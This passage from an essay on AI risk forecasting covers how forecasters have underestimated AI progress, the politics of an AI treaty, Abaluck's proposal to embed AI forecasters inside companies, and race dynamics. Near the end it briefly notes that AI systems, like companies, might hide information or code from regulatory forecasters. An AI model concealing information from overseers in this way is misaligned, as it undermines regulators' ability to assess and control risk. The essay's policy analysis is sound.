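*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the more basic objection that there are no comparable past cases from which to estimate the risk of extinction caused by AI. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The essay acknowledges that the difference is one of degree, since choosing a comparison group always takes some judgment.

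The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) partly addresses this problem by also forecasting smaller harms. AIRO covers epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents involving misaligned AI at several levels of severity, such as 100,000 deaths or \$220 billion in damage. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median panel expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do \$100 billion in damage. Both groups think that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, so people will be able to check these forecasts much sooner than forecasts of larger harms.

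Harford thinks we might well learn something about larger losses from smaller ones, but a good record of forecasting the smaller ones wouldn't prove that a system can forecast the larger ones. A system could be excellent at forecasting cyberattacks and still be wrong about whether an AI would ever try to seize power, because the causes are different. Testing systems on smaller losses would mainly rule out those that can't forecast even these.

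### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of risk depend partly on how fast AI improves, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated this. For example, one hypothetical ability the biology experts considered was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The median respondent expected AI to do this after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test, they found that language models already had.

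Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, collected many similar cases. The 5% forecast in the table comes from Alexander, and the rest of the table draws on Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The Millennium problems are seven famous math problems, each with a \$1 million prize.

| Forecast | Forecaster | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem in about 2054 | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median, December 2024) | OpenAI announced an AI solution to one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026 |
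| 7% chance of a Millennium problem by December 2027 | Todd | Same |
| 5% chance of a Millennium problem in 2026 | Top human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | Same |
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI has an 80% success rate on three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |

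Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the same error among superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. Most of this evidence is about human forecasters. Alexander says AI forecasters have made the same mistake, but there are far fewer published examples.

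Some well-known predictions overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public claims about AI. Four of the five it had settled by September had failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because the claims were chosen for being loud, its results are a poor guide to the accuracy of careful forecasts. According to Todd, AI has also progressed only 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. There is therefore clearer evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities than that they have underestimated its effects on the world.

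Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. One was that in early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI, which compiles the ECI, found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. A forecast halfway between those rates, 10 points a year, would have fallen another 4 points behind each year.

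He also misread the early part of growth curves. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in one year, adding two points a year gives a forecast of 12% four years later, while doubling it each year gives 64%. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes.

Sempere suggests a cause that would be harder to fix. Forecasters may have adapted to a long period of fairly slow technological change, when predicting no change was usually right. Machine forecasters may have the same bias, since Metaculus reminds its own bots that the world mostly changes slowly. This advice suits most tournament questions but could be badly wrong on questions about AI.

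Some experts told Alexander that there may be no problem to explain. A possible defence is that the misses in the table mostly share one cause. Someone who gave the faster trend a 20% chance of continuing would have been wrong about nearly every benchmark, but could still be well calibrated. This defence gets weaker every year, though, because if such surprises have a 20% chance each year, three in a row should happen less than 1% of the time.

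Underestimating AI progress probably also means underestimating risk. The median panel expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow up to 2030, and 5% if it is rapid. Considering only these two scenarios, someone who accepts those figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the risk at 1.8%, while someone who gives it a 60% chance should put it at 3.4%. A user of AIRO could make a similar correction, but would first need to know how much progress the models' forecasts are based on.

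### Politics and the treaty

Better forecasts of AI's abilities may not be enough. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture increasingly determine how AI will go, and that these are much harder to predict. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*. It correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, but wrongly predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines. *AI 2027* was also roughly right about technology. It predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another.

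Politics can change quickly after a forecast is made. In a recent survey, FRI's panel of experts gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count under the resolution criteria because the models had already been released. The forecasts may yet prove reasonable, but a company that had read them as the chance of any government interference would have been badly prepared for the suspension.

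Nardo's evidence mostly concerns people who became good at forecasting AI by extending trends on graphs. Superforecasters earned their reputation on political questions, and the best AI systems now match them in tournaments that include many such questions. So machine forecasts might be more useful on the politics of AI than on its abilities, at least over the next year or so.

This affects how to judge Alexander's response to the 1% and 2.2% forecasts for a verified US-China treaty to slow AI. He kept supporting the campaign for the treaty, partly because AI experts, including people in his own movement, had beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI, though mainly on technical progress. A treaty depends on two governments, and Alexander gives no evidence that his movement predicts governments better than AI forecasters do.

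Even with a 1% chance of a treaty, the campaign could still be worthwhile. Suppose it would raise that chance to 1.5%, and a treaty would cut the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe from 6% to 4%. The campaign would then lower the risk by 0.5% × 2%, or one in 10,000. A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the campaign would save about 80,000 lives on average. Alexander needed a forecast of how much the campaign would change the treaty's chances, and the same forecast for other uses of the money.

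He thinks that people who work on AI safety would be easier to persuade than politicians, and that good forecasts of AI could therefore soon guide grants and policy work. But his own case suggests that they may resist too, especially when a forecast threatens a project they have already chosen.

### Forecasts in AI rules

Some rules already call for forecasts. Companies can sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign are expected to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on outside forecasts and surveys. An AI system could produce the distribution cheaply, but the record of forecasts about AI progress suggests that its dates might be too late.

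Many proposals for regulating AI would apply only after a model has shown a dangerous ability. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes using forecasts to trigger regulation earlier. He notes that commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and OpenAI's safety framework, also call for anticipating risks before release. Under his proposal, a government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasters inside each leading company, with access to code, training runs and research notes. They would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months, assuming the company continued as planned. If the probability crossed a threshold, the company would have to pause until the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

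Each question would be as precise as a betting contract. Abaluck gives the example of OpenAI releasing a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The forecasters would estimate the chance that, within about a year, the model contributes substantially to an incident that kills at least a million people. To protect trade secrets, the forecasters would output only probabilities, with sealed explanations for the regulator.

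The access could give these forecasters an advantage over outsiders, and Abaluck proposes testing for that advantage on frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security failures. But those tests can't show what probability of disaster should trigger action. Abaluck says a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly require action and leaves lower thresholds for later work. The choice of forecaster would matter as much as the threshold. A rule that triggered at a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2050 would stop a company if the regulator used GPT-6 Astra's forecast, but not if it used Opus 5's.

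Companies would also have a reason to hide information from the forecasters, and AI systems might too. Abaluck proposes audits and heavy penalties for companies but admits that nobody can entirely prevent models from hiding code. It would therefore be risky to drop other safety checks because a forecast is low.

A less drastic use of forecasts is to price insurance. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Unlike a probability alone, a price also accounts for how much a disaster would cost.

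### Whether forecasts could speed up a race

A forecast that powerful AI is near might make governments and companies hurry to build it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discuss a related worry, that building useful AI tools could speed up AI progress. Forecasting tools probably add little to that progress, because they mostly run on general models that companies build for other reasons. The forecasts themselves could have a larger effect, by making rivals hurry.

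Suppose a government would have to give up 5, in any unit, to speed up its national AI programme. If transformative AI arrives this decade, being ahead would bring an expected gain of 20. At a 20% chance of arrival, the gain is worth 4, so the government doesn't race. If a new forecast raises the chance to 60%, the gain is worth 12, so the government races. Now suppose it also learns that racing would create dangers with an expected harm of 20 if transformative AI arrives. The harm cancels the gain whatever the chance of arrival, so the government has no reason to race.

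A forecast of arrival dates alone is therefore more likely to start a race than one that also covers the risks. But a government may count only the harm to its own people. If it puts the danger at 10 and the chance of arrival at 60%, it still expects a net gain of 6 from racing, which is more than the cost of 5. Avoiding a race would then take an agreement between rivals as well as a good forecast. A forecaster that both sides trusted could help by showing each side how much danger a race would put it in, but each would still need a way to check that the other had slowed down.

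Public forecasts would probably do little to encourage AI companies further. Todd finds that their leaders were the most optimistic group about AI progress and only slightly too optimistic, so machine forecasts would often have predicted slower progress than the leaders expected. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines one such prediction, which it interprets as including AI that can do virtually all AI research by itself. Governments are more likely to learn something new from a public forecast, and could respond with either safety rules or a larger national programme. AIRO publishes its forecast of AI capabilities alongside its forecasts of catastrophe, but a minister who wants a larger programme can still quote only the capabilities forecast.
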